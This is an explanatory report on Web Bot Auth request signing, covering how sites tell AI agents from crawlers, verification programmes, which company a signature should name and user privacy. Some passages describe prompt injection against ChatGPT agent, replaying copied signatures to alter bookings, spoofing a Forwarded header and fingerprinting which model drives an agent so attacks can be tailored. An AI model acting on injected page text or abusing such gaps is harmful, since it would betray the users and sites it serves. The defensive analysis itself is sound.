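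Traditional crawlers are the easiest to recognise. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to a test site by 30 people, six AI agents and three crawlers, with 30 visits from each agent and crawler. Either encryption options or request headers alone identified all three crawlers with a score of 1. Unlike all six agents, none of the crawlers ran the scripts on the pages. This result may not hold for newer crawlers, which Nottingham notes increasingly use full browsers without a visible window. Such a crawler would look more like an agent.

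*Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examined the logs of a small institute that publishes water-quality data for New York State. The site received over 150,000 page hits in 20 days, many of them at regular, mechanical intervals. The study roughly estimated the share of AI bots and crawlers at 80–95%, based partly on the argument that a regional site has few human readers around the world. Nobody could check which visitors were bots.

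Agents are harder to distinguish from people by network data alone. Detection scores improve greatly when the site also examines the browser or the visitor's behaviour.

| Study | Visitors | Weakest type of evidence | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, 30 people, three crawlers | Encryption options: 0.74 | Behaviour: 1.00, crawlers excluded |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents, browser automation tools, people | Encryption options: 0.42 | All evidence combined: 0.99 |
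| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, 56 students | Browser attributes: 0.82 | Browser and behaviour combined: 1.00 |

The best scores probably overstate what a working site could achieve. In all three studies, the researchers trained and tested their systems on the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a task left out of training, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser attributes raised it to at least 0.93, but this may partly be because the students used their own computers, so none happened to share a browser fingerprint with an agent. The researchers warn that such overlaps could occur in practice. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from only two Linux laptops.

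Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. Wang and colleagues' system needed about a minute of activity to approach its best score using both types of evidence, and about three minutes using behaviour alone. Many of the agents would have finished their task by then. Kang and colleagues' system passed a score of 0.6 after three requests. That score might justify a closer look at a visitor but would be a poor basis for blocking one.

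Behaviour can even reveal which AI model is driving an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. Their system identified individual models with scores of up to 0.96. It assumed the site already knew the visitor was an agent, and it did little better than chance when a different control program drove the same models. Training on both programs brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. *Known By Their Actions* treats this as a security risk, since a malicious site could choose attacks that work on a particular model. Leaving the model developer's name out of a signature may therefore not keep it secret.

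### Borderline cases

A chat fetcher responds to a person's question, as an agent does, but only reads pages, as a crawler does. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested these fetchers for *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) by asking AI services questions about pages on sites the researchers ran, where they could log every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers typically sent one request per question, while xAI's sent six. None of the three appeared to run the pages' scripts.

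In every completed trial through the companies' APIs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question using a page they had fetched for a different customer. OpenAI reused its copy for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could still give outdated answers after a day or more. Google fetched the test pages again each time.

A chat fetcher is therefore closer to a crawler for signing purposes. It submits no forms, so a copied signature exposes little as long as the signature covers the HTTP method. A key for each user would mislead the site, because the fetched page may later be used to answer people who had nothing to do with the request. The airline also can't count interested travellers from signed fetches, since one fetched page may be used to answer many questions.

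A research agent can resemble a crawler in the number of pages it requests. If a user asks for a comparison of an airline's baggage rules on every route, the agent may open hundreds of the airline's pages while the user waits. The airline can limit requests from each signer, but that limit applies to all of the signer's users together. If the start-up running the agent signs a thousand requests, the airline can't tell from the signature whether 200 people opened five pages each or one person opened a thousand. The start-up could add a signed header with a random label for each task. The airline could then slow down one large task without learning who requested it or delaying other users' tasks.

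Scheduled tasks look like crawls in their timing. Suppose the traveller tells the assistant to check the New York fare every morning and buy a ticket if it falls below $400. The visits come at regular times with nobody waiting, so the airline can delay them, but nobody is there to confirm a price or answer a question either. The daily checks only read a page and need little more protection than a crawl. The purchase needs a signature that covers the whole order, and Meunier and Major advise agents to sign each request just before sending it. The time in that signature shows when the assistant signed the order, but the traveller may have given the instruction weeks earlier.

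## Who signs today, and how do verification programmes sort agents from crawlers?

Web Bot Auth suits both crawlers and agents, but agent services have adopted it faster. Most known signers run browsers on their own servers for users to direct. The largest crawlers still rely mainly on published IP addresses.

### Who signs what

OpenAI signs the requests from ChatGPT Work's remote browser and publishes the keys at chatgpt.com. Most services that check these signatures list the browser under an older name, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gives site owners a User-Agent string and a list of IP addresses, rather than signatures, to identify OAI-SearchBot, the crawler that indexes pages for ChatGPT's search.

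Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, which browses sites when users ask it to. It signs them as agent.bot.goog, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent text as well. Google added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for checking the signatures on 4 May, according to its *Changelog*. Google suggests that, to save time, a site may answer a request first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. An airline could do that for a page of fares, but not for a payment, which would go through before the check.

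Sites appear to verify Anthropic's bots by IP address. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) gives official IP lists, but mentions no signatures, for ClaudeBot (the training crawler), Claude-User (the chat fetcher) and Claude-Agent (which browses for users from Anthropic's servers). Sites can't verify requests that the coding tool Claude Code sends from users' own devices.

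Amazon rents remote browsers to developers through AgentCore Browser. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* announced request signing for the service on 30 October 2025. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, can also stop agents that a site wants. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Walmart's checks stopped Meta's agent Muse, though Walmart told reporters that this was not intended.

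AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* says that signing in AgentCore is still a preview feature, which developers have to switch on when they create a browser. The feature depends on a browser extension that works only in the browser's default context, so AWS warns that signing fails when a developer's code opens a new window or context. A site could therefore receive both signed and unsigned requests from one agent during one task.

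Anchor Browser also hosts browsers for agents. Its chief executive, Raman, writes in *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work* that Anchor signs the traffic of every session with its own key. Raman contrasts this with companies that alter their browsers and route traffic through home internet connections to look human. The first group of signing agents that Cloudflare recognised, in August 2025, included Anchor, ChatGPT agent, Browserbase and Block's Goose.

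DataDome found on 10 November that half of the requests from Meta's Muse on its network had no signature, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Muse had also just moved its keys from meta.com to muse.ai. Because a signer is identified by the address of its keys, a site that accepted only the meta.com signer stopped recognising Muse.

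ExaSearchBot, which indexes pages for the search company Exa, is an exception among crawlers in that its official verification method is signatures. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Bingbot, Applebot and Amazonbot all have IP lists. Google's crawler team gave a reason for this difference at the IETF's July 2025 meeting. An IP address identifies a crawler only if no other client uses it, and the team said that meeting this condition is seriously hard for new crawlers. An established crawler with its own addresses gains less from signing than a browser host that rents space in a shared cloud.

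### A signed request from ChatGPT agent

In August 2025 the bot-detection company Castle sent ChatGPT agent to a test page and recorded its requests. The agent's browser sent data to `/info_device` on deviceandbrowserinfo.com in an HTTP POST request.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | `"https://chatgpt.com"` | The site can find the signer's keys at this address |
| Covered components | `@authority`, `@method`, `@path`, `signature-agent` | The signature covers the site's name, the method, the path and the signer's address |
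| `created` | `1754053298` | 13:01:38 UTC on 1 August 2025 |
| `expires` | `1754056898` | One hour later |
| `keyid` | `otMq...bdg` | The fingerprint of a key in OpenAI's directory |
| `nonce` | A random value | The site can refuse a second request with the same value |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | This is a Web Bot Auth signature |
| `alg` | `ed25519` | The signature algorithm |

OpenAI signed the request's method and path, which is more than the protocol requires, but not the body. Someone who copied the signature from a booking could therefore send different passenger details to the same path for the rest of the hour that the signature was valid.

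A site could prevent that by keeping a record of the nonces it has seen and rejecting repeats. Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces, so it advises signers to let signatures expire after about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's signature was valid for an hour. That was probably a standard setting, since the programmer Simon Willison captured a request three days later with the same key, covered components and lifetime.

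The address is in the older form, without a label, and OpenAI's help page still showed it that way in late November 2026. Google uses the newer form, with the label `g`.

A site can check these signatures without a verification programme, but the details are easy to get wrong. When the ticket seller SeatGeek wrote its own check for ChatGPT agent, the pitfalls included leaving search terms in the path, adding a second pair of quotation marks to the signer's address and assuming the signed parts always come in the same order. Its engineers found such mistakes by running real requests through Cloudflare's open-source checker and comparing the results.

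None of these fields shows whether the visitor is an agent or a crawler. OpenAI's key directory listed the purpose of its key as "ai", which would describe the crawler GPTBot just as well. A site has to distinguish them some other way, and many sites leave that to a verification programme.

### Cloudflare's first scheme and its replacement

Cloudflare already had a list of verified bots, which work for their owners, when it added a second class, signed agents, in August 2025. Lee set three conditions for the new class: end users rather than one company generally direct the agent, its infrastructure signs its requests, and it follows Cloudflare's policy.

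Under Cloudflare's classification, two requests from the same browser software could fall into different classes, depending on who directed them. Cloudflare classed Browser Rendering, its remote browser service, as a signed agent because customers can use it for many purposes. URL Scanner uses Browser Rendering to open and examine web addresses, but Cloudflare classed it as a verified bot because Cloudflare's Radar team directs its traffic and it has its own signature.

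On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare put both classes under one status, Verified. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* now describes who can direct a bot separately from what the bot does.

| Question | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has Cloudflare approved it? | Verified bot or signed agent | Verified |
| Who can direct it? | Implied by the class | Direct (one operator) or Intermediary (many end users) |
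| What does it do? | One category, such as AI Crawler | One or more of 11 behaviours, such as Search, Training, Agent or Transact |
| How does it prove its identity? | Signed agents had to sign; verified bots had other options | A signature, an IP list with a stable User-Agent text, or reverse DNS |

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as Intermediary, while Cloudflare labels its Robots API, a program that fetches sites' robots.txt files, as Direct. Both the agent and the Robots API sign their requests.

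The new scheme is in effect an admission that the first one bundled together things that don't always go together. A signature never marked a visitor as an agent, because URL Scanner signed its requests too. The verified list also included more than bots that worked for their owners. Its AI Assistant category was for bots that respond to a user's action, such as Perplexity's chat fetcher. A program that read a page for a user could therefore be a verified bot, while one that clicked through the page for that user was a signed agent.

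Knowing who directs a bot also doesn't tell a site what the bot is doing. The travel start-up's assistant and a fare scraper might both rent browsers from one host, and end users would direct both. An airline that wants bookings but not scraping needs to tell them apart by behaviour. But the behaviour labels help less with an Intermediary such as a browser host, because Cloudflare can't know in advance what every customer of the host will do.

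Cloudflare also admits that a site may trust an Intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it. It calls this problem transitive trust and is experimenting with a header that names the party behind a request. According to Lee and Becker, Cloudflare used to allow all verified bots by default, but now a Verified bot's access depends on the site's settings for each behaviour. Bots without Verified status are still blocked by default.

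When the scheme launched, site owners couldn't use the Direct and Intermediary labels as separate fields in their firewall rules, which still relied on the older categories. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced controls for personal agents in November 2026, and site owners can now allow or block OpenAI's agent by name.

In a paper that month, Cloudflare's Bryan Becker went further, arguing that a site sees a hosted agent instead of its user and needs new ways to recognise that user and hold them accountable (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Sites have been able to block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask people to turn them off, but Becker expects that to stop working once most traffic comes from agents. The paper gave no figure for agents' current share of traffic.

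### How other programmes label the same agent

OpenAI's instructions for site owners describe how four companies handle its remote browser. All four check its signatures automatically, but they name and categorise it differently.

| Programme | Name for the agent | Where site owners find it |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | AI Fetchers and Agents |
| Cloudflare | "dots, OpenAI", or ChatGPT Operator in firewall rules | Personal Agents |
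| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT Agent | Known Bots & Crawlers, or AI Agents Permissions, depending on the product |
| Vercel | `chatgpt-operator` | Nothing to set, because Vercel lets it in already |

Akamai groups browser agents with chat fetchers, as Cloudflare does under its "Agent" behaviour. In the summer, Akamai had listed ChatGPT Agent in a broader category for all AI bots.

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, offers the most detailed control. One of its products lists the agent among crawlers and lets a site allow it as a whole. Another, AgenticTrust, lets a site decide which actions a trusted agent may take, according to the company's announcement of its work with AWS. An airline could, for example, let the agent search for fares but not buy a ticket.

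HUMAN Security's profile *ChatGPT Agent* calls the agent "high-trust" and says sites can verify it cryptographically. It also warns that the agent can act with a logged-in user's privileges and is susceptible to prompt injection, in which text on a page tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. A valid signature would not reveal such an attack.

The stakes are rising as the agent gains abilities. By late November, OpenAI had removed its warning that the browser could not sign in to websites or pay, and was encouraging sites that use HUMAN to let verified traffic through sign-in and checkout. This suggests that the browser can now sign in and pay.

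As a signer, AWS registers AgentCore's public keys with bot-control companies, and it lists Cloudflare, HUMAN, Akamai and DataDome as supported. It tells developers that a site using one of these services may reject all bots, accept only signed ones or admit signed agents to certain parts of the site.

### How much agent traffic carries a signature

HUMAN has published some of the most detailed recent counts of agent traffic. In October 2026, Muse made 59% of the agent requests to sites and apps that HUMAN protects, up from 40% in September. OpenAI's agents made about 30%, including 15.9% from ChatGPT agent. In total, agents made about eight times as many requests in October as in August.

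These figures cover only sites that HUMAN protects, and they leave out crawlers. They also aren't counts of signed traffic, because HUMAN identifies agents from their behaviour and User-Agent text as well as from signatures. Its report doesn't break down Muse's requests by identification method.

If Muse signed half of its requests on HUMAN's network, as it did on DataDome's, and ChatGPT agent signed all of its own, signed requests from these two would make up about 45% of the agent requests HUMAN counted. This rough estimate combines data from different networks and dates. It leaves out any signed requests from smaller agents and from the browser in OpenAI's Codex application, which made 8.8% of the requests and may or may not sign them.

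Most of this traffic is browsing. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages, and 1.9% went to checkout and payment pages, where a signature that doesn't cover the request body is most dangerous. The checkout figure doesn't measure purchases, since an agent can open a checkout page without placing an order.

A site's own logs may not show how many requests are signed. Search Engine Journal's logs had no signature data, so it relied on the User-Agent text. It estimated that ExaSearchBot made 12,500 requests a day to its site, while Google-Agent made only three.

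### Who decides which agents get in

The first objection to the verification programmes is that they treat agents as a kind of crawler. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) supported signing each request but argued that Cloudflare had added agents to a system designed for bots. Agents had to apply through the same process as crawlers and had no standard way to state their purpose, show a user's consent or provide a receipt.

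Nemethi also objected to minimum traffic levels. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that the bot could be found in a sample of Cloudflare's traffic. If the travel start-up's assistant handled 50 bookings a day and each took 15 requests, it would have made 750 requests and not qualified, however well it behaved.

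Cloudflare's 2026 policy partly answers both complaints. It includes behaviours for agents and purchases, and neither of its two stated tests, honest identification and non-abusive behaviour, requires a minimum volume. But the second test still mostly covers crawler faults, such as ignoring robots.txt, sending too many requests or evading a site's preferences, so an assistant that booked a flight its user never wanted could pass.

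The other main objection is that a few companies decide which bots count as trustworthy. Cloudflare's decisions matter especially because so many sites use its network, and Lee and Becker themselves call the loss of trusted status "a deterrent with teeth". In Perplexity's case, Cloudflare itself gathered the evidence, concluded that the company was not following sites' directives, removed it from its verified bots and added rules to detect its crawling. Cloudflare also runs bots and a browser service that appear in its own directory.

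Cloudflare's review process is hard to see from outside. An operator can see that Cloudflare has rejected its application but must contact support to learn why, according to the October 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. The process affects a growing number of companies, since the directory has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

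Registration also makes a signature less portable than the protocol is meant to make it. Cloudflare counts traffic as verified only after the operator has registered its key directory, and AWS warns that AgentCore's signing works only at sites that use a supported bot-control company. A new browser host would have to get each of these companies to accept it. In The Good Men Project's *No Clicks, No Ads, No Traffic*, Enrique Dans similarly asks whether the result will be open standards or private networks in which each platform chooses which agents to admit and charges for admission.

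There is a good case for some vetting, since a signature doesn't show how the signer behaves and a small site can't investigate hundreds of operators. Nemethi accepts that manual review and traffic minimums help keep the verified label trustworthy. Site owners can also overrule the programmes, and a site with enough engineers can check signatures itself, as SeatGeek has shown.

Cloudflare has responded to the complaints about admission mainly by changing its procedures. Lee and Becker promised a more open and transparent process in July 2026. In August, Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) let operators track and edit their applications and declare how their bots use content. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuing checks on whether approved bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they have sent too many requests.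 These checks should make approval depend less on a single review, but Cloudflare still makes the decision.

Two other efforts could spread that power more widely. In October 2025, Cloudflare and Amazon's AgentCore team published a common format for registries of signing agents, which could help sites use lists from several sources. In November 2026, Cloudflare announced a coalition to take its work on agents and their users to standards bodies. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has not named the members, so outsiders can't yet judge how independent the coalition will be from the company.

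## Which company should the signature name?

When the travel start-up's assistant books a flight, the signature could name the model's developer (Anthropic), the company that runs the assistant (the start-up), or the browser's host (Browserbase). The start-up's name is the most useful to the airline, because the start-up decides what the assistant does and can correct its faults. But browser hosts usually hold the signing key today, so the airline sees the host's name instead.

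### Why name a company at all

The working group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), allows a bot to authenticate as belonging to a company or developer, or as part of a product such as a search engine.

Naming the operator gives the airline someone to contact. Suppose a bug makes the assistant reload one page of fares every second. The airline can report the bug to the operator and keep selling tickets to the assistant's users, whereas if it knew only the IP address, it could do little except block that address.

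A name also gives the operator a reputation to lose. At the working group's November 2025 meeting, Martin Thomson described the problem as one of reputation, which would let sites offer some bots better service, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. The risk of losing a reputation deters abuse only when the reputation is worth more than the abuse would earn, so it is more likely to deter an operator with a year of good conduct at thousands of sites than a scraper that registered its domain this morning.

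Operators benefit too, because a signature protects them from impostors. According to the IETF's minutes, Google's crawler team told the July 2025 meeting that it wanted to stop other bots from damaging its crawler's reputation. Meunier and Major add that some operators may need to identify their automated systems to comply with regulations.

### Three companies behind one booking

These benefits depend on naming a company that can act on a complaint. In the start-up's booking, each of the three companies has some control over the assistant.

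| Question | Anthropic (model developer) | Start-up (agent operator) | Browserbase (browser host) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop abuse? | It can cut off the start-up's access to the model | It can stop one user, correct the assistant or shut it down | It can close the browser session or the start-up's account |
| Does it hold the signing key? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Would the airline recognise it? | Very likely | Probably not | Perhaps, through a verification programme |

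The airline would learn little about this booking from a signature that named Anthropic, even though Anthropic is the best-known company involved. Anthropic's model, Claude, reads the page and chooses the next click, while the browser at Browserbase sends the request. If the signature named Anthropic, every developer who bought access to Claude would benefit from Anthropic's reputation, and Anthropic would take the blame for whatever they built. The name in the signature would also change if the start-up switched to another company's model, even though its customers and their bookings stayed the same.

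A model developer is a better candidate when it fetches the page itself. In Cloudflare's example, a person types a question into one company's app, which uses another company's AI assistant to fetch a page. The assistant's operator runs the servers and can sign the request, but the app triggered it.

Browserbase can stop abuse fastest because it can close a browser in the middle of a task. But it didn't write the assistant's instructions, so it can't easily tell whether the assistant is faulty or is following them. If Browserbase closes the start-up's account, it stops every traveller's booking, whereas the start-up can suspend just the user causing trouble.

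*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) makes two further objections to naming the host. An agent that moves to another host loses its identity and any access that sites have granted it. Accountability also falls on the host, not on the party that directs the agent. Singh has built software for an alternative in which operators hold their own keys, so he or she has an interest in the outcome, but both objections follow from how host signing works.

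None of the three companies does best on every test. I would give most weight to control, because an unknown operator can become known, but even a well-known developer can't correct an assistant that someone else runs.

### The last agent in the chain

At the July 2025 meeting, a participant asked which agent in a chain should identify itself. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, answered that the intention was for the last agent to do so. In the start-up's booking, the last agent is the browser at Browserbase, which sends the request to the airline.

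This rule is simple to apply. The last agent has the finished request, so it can sign any part of it, and the airline has only one signer to look up. When one company runs the whole service, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, the signature also names the right company.

It works less well when companies rent infrastructure from each other. Thibault Meunier told the same meeting that when other organisations send requests through Cloudflare's services, Cloudflare appears to be the sender. Google's reCAPTCHA team, which works on distinguishing people from bots, eventually wanted to see the whole chain of agents and to handle platforms that many customers share.

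A host could follow the rule and still separate its customers by giving each one its own key and address, such as startup.host.example. Singh recommends separate addresses for services that publish keys for many operators, because existing software treats each address as a different signer. But the start-up would lose its address if it changed hosts. To keep the same identity, it would need to publish its keys at an address it controls, such as assistant.example.

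### Two signatures on one request

The start-up and the host can both sign the same request, because Meunier and Major allow a request to carry several signatures, each with its own key and address. In their example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs first, as agent.alice.example, and the browser signs one second later, as browser.example.

| Part of the request | Agent's signature covers it | Browser's signature covers it |
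|---|---|---|
| Method, site name and path | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's address | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's signature settings | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's signature value | No | Yes |
| Browser's address | No | Yes |

The browser's signature is the outer one because it covers both the request and the agent's signature. The settings include a list of the parts that the agent signed, but not their contents. For example, the list shows that the agent signed a path, but not which path.

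The browser must therefore sign the same parts too. Suppose it signed only the site's name and the agent's signature, address and settings. An attacker could copy all the headers from a request for a page of fares and attach them to a request to cancel a booking. The agent's signature would fail because the path had changed, but the browser's would still pass, and a careless site might conclude that the agent had taken part in the cancellation. Because the browser also signs the method and path, its signature fails too.

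If the browser has changed something that the agent signed, such as the path, it can't vouch for the agent's signature in this way. Meunier and Major require the browser to sign the new request independently and leave the agent's signature unchanged. The site checks each signature separately, so a valid signature from the browser doesn't make up for an invalid one from the agent.

Even when both signatures pass, the site can't conclude that Alice's agent authorised the browser, because the agent's signature doesn't include browser.example. Someone who copied the agent's headers could send the same request through a different browser, which could add its own outer signature, and both would pass. The outer signature proves only that the browser had the agent's signature when it signed.

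The agent could also sign the browser's address, which the protocol allows. The signature would show which browser the agent expected to use, but the site would still need a rule about what permission that implied. Meunier and Major leave delegation, including any such rule, to a separate document.

Two signatures would suit the start-up and its browser host, but they are awkward to produce. A single click can make a browser send dozens of requests for scripts, images and data. The start-up would have to sign each request before the browser sent it, or sign only the important ones, such as the request that submits the booking form.

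Judging by Cloudflare's August 2026 documentation, Meunier and Major's example would fail Cloudflare's checker. The checker rejects signer addresses with labels, such as `agent` and `browser`, and the setting that links a signature to its label. The example needs both. It also omits the expiry times that their own protocol requires, so developers shouldn't copy it as it stands.

### Transitive trust and the Forwarded header

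Cloudflare's experimental header is a simpler way to name the company behind a host, and is meant to solve the problem of transitive trust. The host would add one line to each request:

```
Forwarded: for="openai"
```

If the airline has chosen to allow OpenAI, then Lee and Becker want that choice to apply whether OpenAI sends the request directly or through several trusted intermediaries. The header can also declare what the operator will do with the page. For example, `use="reference"` means the operator may index the page, quote excerpts and link back.

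Cloudflare's pages are inconsistent about whom the header names. Its Web Bot Auth documentation describes the value as the operator's identity, while its page on verified bots describes it as information about the end user. The sample value is a company, which fits the first description better. If the header names the operator, Browserbase would name the start-up, and the airline would still not learn which traveller sent the assistant.

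Nothing in the header proves that the name is true. Petersson and Nilsson (2014) created the header in *Forwarded HTTP Extension* so that proxies, which pass on requests for other computers, could report where a request came from. They warn that any computer that handles a request, including the one that first sent it, can change the header. A scraper could write `for="openai"` in its own requests without OpenAI's knowledge.

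A site can accept the header only from companies it trusts, and Cloudflare's design depends on this. But Petersson and Nilsson point out that a trusted proxy may pass on false information from someone else. If the start-up sends its requests to Browserbase through another company, Browserbase may know only that company and have to rely on it for the start-up's name.

Signing the header would help a little. If Browserbase included the header in its signature, nobody could alter the name afterwards without making the signature invalid. The airline would know that Browserbase had named the start-up, but it would still have to trust Browserbase to be right. A second signature from the start-up would be stronger evidence, because Browserbase couldn't produce it without the start-up's key.

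The sample value also breaks the header's existing format. Petersson and Nilsson allow an IP address, the word "unknown" or a label that begins with an underscore, so software that follows the standard strictly could reject `openai` but accept `_openai`. They intended these labels to hide who was behind a proxy and recommended a new random one for each request unless the site needs a stable label. Cloudflare needs stable names that sites recognise, but its documentation doesn't specify who would assign them or prohibit two companies from using the same one.

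Still, the header would be much easier to adopt than a second signature, because the start-up wouldn't need a key and Browserbase already knows which customer is using each browser. When an agent is only reading fares, the airline might reasonably accept the word of a host it trusts.

### A card with the operator's details

The airline couldn't get an email address or learn what the assistant does from the name alone. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a Signature Agent Card, a file in which a signer describes itself. The web address in a signed request can lead to the card, which leads to the signer's keys.

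| Information on the card | What the start-up might declare |
|---|---|
| Name and web page | The assistant's name and a page about how it works |
| Contacts | A support email address |
| Trigger | `fetcher`, because users initiate its requests |
| Purpose | Why it collects data |
| User-Agent text | The text that its browsers send |
| robots.txt name and rules | The name it answers to and the rules it obeys |
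| Expected request rate | An average of 10 requests a second and a maximum of 100 |
| Rate control | How a site can ask it to slow down |

The card may also list the pages the bot usually visits and link to its published IP addresses. The only required entry is the card's own address, and only if a site fetches the card from there, so a valid card could omit both the operator's name and contact details.

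The card would help a site distinguish agents from crawlers, because its other trigger value, `crawler`, means autonomous scanning. But a browser host serves both kinds of customer, so neither value would describe the host accurately. Singh suggests a separate card for each operator that shares a key-publishing service, and a browser host could likewise have a separate card for each customer. The proposal has no fields for naming the model developer, the browser host or the other companies in a chain.

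A card is also only the signer's description of itself. The airline could email the contact address or compare the declared request rate with its logs, though the June 2026 draft doesn't yet settle the format for rate limits. It couldn't check the stated purpose as easily. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe registries, lists of cards that anyone can publish. A registry's owner could vet the entries, but the airline would then have to decide whether to trust that owner.

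### Who loses when every bot has a name?

Better identification makes it easier for a site to admit well-known companies and turn everyone else away. An airline might allow OpenAI's agent because its customers use ChatGPT, but never review the start-up's assistant, which then has no chance to show that it behaves well. At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor said that if sites and evasive bots kept trying to outwit each other anyway, signing would mainly give well-resourced companies a fast lane. Mark Nottingham acknowledged that reputations build up over time and could concentrate traffic in a few bots.

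The smallest operators may struggle even to publish a key. Singh points out that individuals and research groups often run agents from home networks or temporary cloud servers and may have no stable website.

Supporters reply that judging bots by IP address already puts small operators at a disadvantage. Nottingham argues that a signature removes this disadvantage, because a small bot's reputation no longer depends on a rented address. Meunier also told the November meeting that the aim was to give bots fair access to the internet. These replies are convincing for an operator that has already earned some trust, but a signature doesn't help a newcomer earn it.

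To solve the publishing problem, Singh proposes a shared service that publishes public keys for many small operators, while each operator keeps its own private key. The service would check that an operator holds the private key, and could also verify its domain or legal identity. But sites would depend on the service being available, so an outage could shut out all its operators at once.

A site could also set conditions for access that don't depend on how well known a company is. Nottingham mentions non-profit status and third-party certification as possible conditions. An airline could admit any agent certified by an independent body, including the start-up's, even if it had never heard of the company.

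Consumer groups, by contrast, may not want to be recognised. Samuel Schlesinger found Gillmor's example of a price-checking bot very compelling and told the IETF meeting that it would be a bad outcome if the group's work let a site block Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation.

One reply is that nobody has to sign. Meunier and Major say their protocol is the wrong choice for a bot that doesn't want to identify itself, and they give sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Nottingham adds that a bot can probably still check prices if a site can't tell it from an ordinary browser. But sites can still block unsigned bots, and if many do, a consumer group will have to disguise its bot as a person. An abusive scraper would use the same disguise, so a site that got better at catching scrapers would also catch the consumer group.

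Rescorla and Barnes propose removing the operator's name. An independent body, which they call an anchor, would vet bots and give each one an anonymous credential. The site would learn which anchor had approved a bot but not which bot it was. The site could still limit each bot's requests, but it couldn't use the credential to favour OpenAI over the start-up if the same anchor had approved both.

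This would not fully solve the price-checking problem. A site could still show one price to all approved bots and another to people, unless the anchor issued credentials to both. It also would not remove every barrier for newcomers, because an anchor could charge for approval (Rescorla and Barnes use a $100 payment as an example) and sites could accept only a few anchors.

The site also couldn't use an anonymous credential to keep a list of allowed companies, audit one bot's behaviour or find out whom to contact. The airline might accept that for a page of fares, in return for a reliable limit on requests. But if the assistant buys the wrong ticket, the airline needs to be able to contact the start-up.

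## Should the site learn who the user is?

A signature that names only the start-up doesn't let the airline act against one abusive user. For that, the airline needs a way to tell the start-up's users apart, though it rarely needs to know who they are.

### Why a site might ask

When Cloudflare detects a request that fits a known attack, it often blocks everything else from the same source. If the source is an agent service, this also blocks all of the service's honest customers, according to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025).

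A site may also want to limit how much each person uses it. Slow clicking used to keep that use down. In Cloudflare's example, someone ordering a pizza sends five requests, one every ten seconds, while an agent in a data centre might send all five within a second.

Sites have long used IP addresses as a rough way to tell visitors apart. This works less well with remote browsers, because their users share addresses. The airline is therefore asking for something it partly had before. But an IP address doesn't give a visitor's name, so losing it justifies only a replacement that tells visitors apart without naming them.

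The last reason is responsibility. Suppose a user has the assistant hold 300 seats and lets every hold lapse. The airline would want that user to bear the cost. The start-up knows who the user is, so the airline can pursue the matter through the start-up if it can show which requests it is complaining about.

### Why a user might object

A person looking up fares in an ordinary browser doesn't give a name. Cloudflare argued in April 2026 that an assistant booking concert tickets is not meaningfully different from a person booking them by hand, and that both need anonymity. It contrasted them with large crawlers, whose operators expect little privacy and gain reliable access by identifying themselves. The comparison between assistant and person holds for privacy but is weaker for load on the site, because an assistant can work much faster.

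Identifying the user would also often be redundant. The airline learns the traveller's name when it issues the ticket, and it recognises a customer who logs in. Most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted were for product and search pages, so a site that demanded a name with every request would mostly collect the names of people who were only browsing.

The IETF's organisers reasoned similarly. According to the minutes of the July 2025 meeting, a participant noted that the draft charter didn't mention people using browsers. David Schinazi replied that this was deliberate, because methods to identify humans already exist. The approved charter also excludes authenticating an agent's end user.

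The most serious objection is that sites could track people across the web if each user had their own key. For this reason, Cloudflare opposed extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to their individual users and called the privacy risk unacceptable.

### How the signature draft softened its advice

*HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier and Major, 6 August 2026) says that a signing key "MUST NOT be tied to a specific human individual". In IETF documents, a capitalized "MUST NOT" is an absolute prohibition.

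Meunier and Major published the next version 12 days later. It still warns of the privacy risk but no longer forbids such keys. The working group adopted this version in September.

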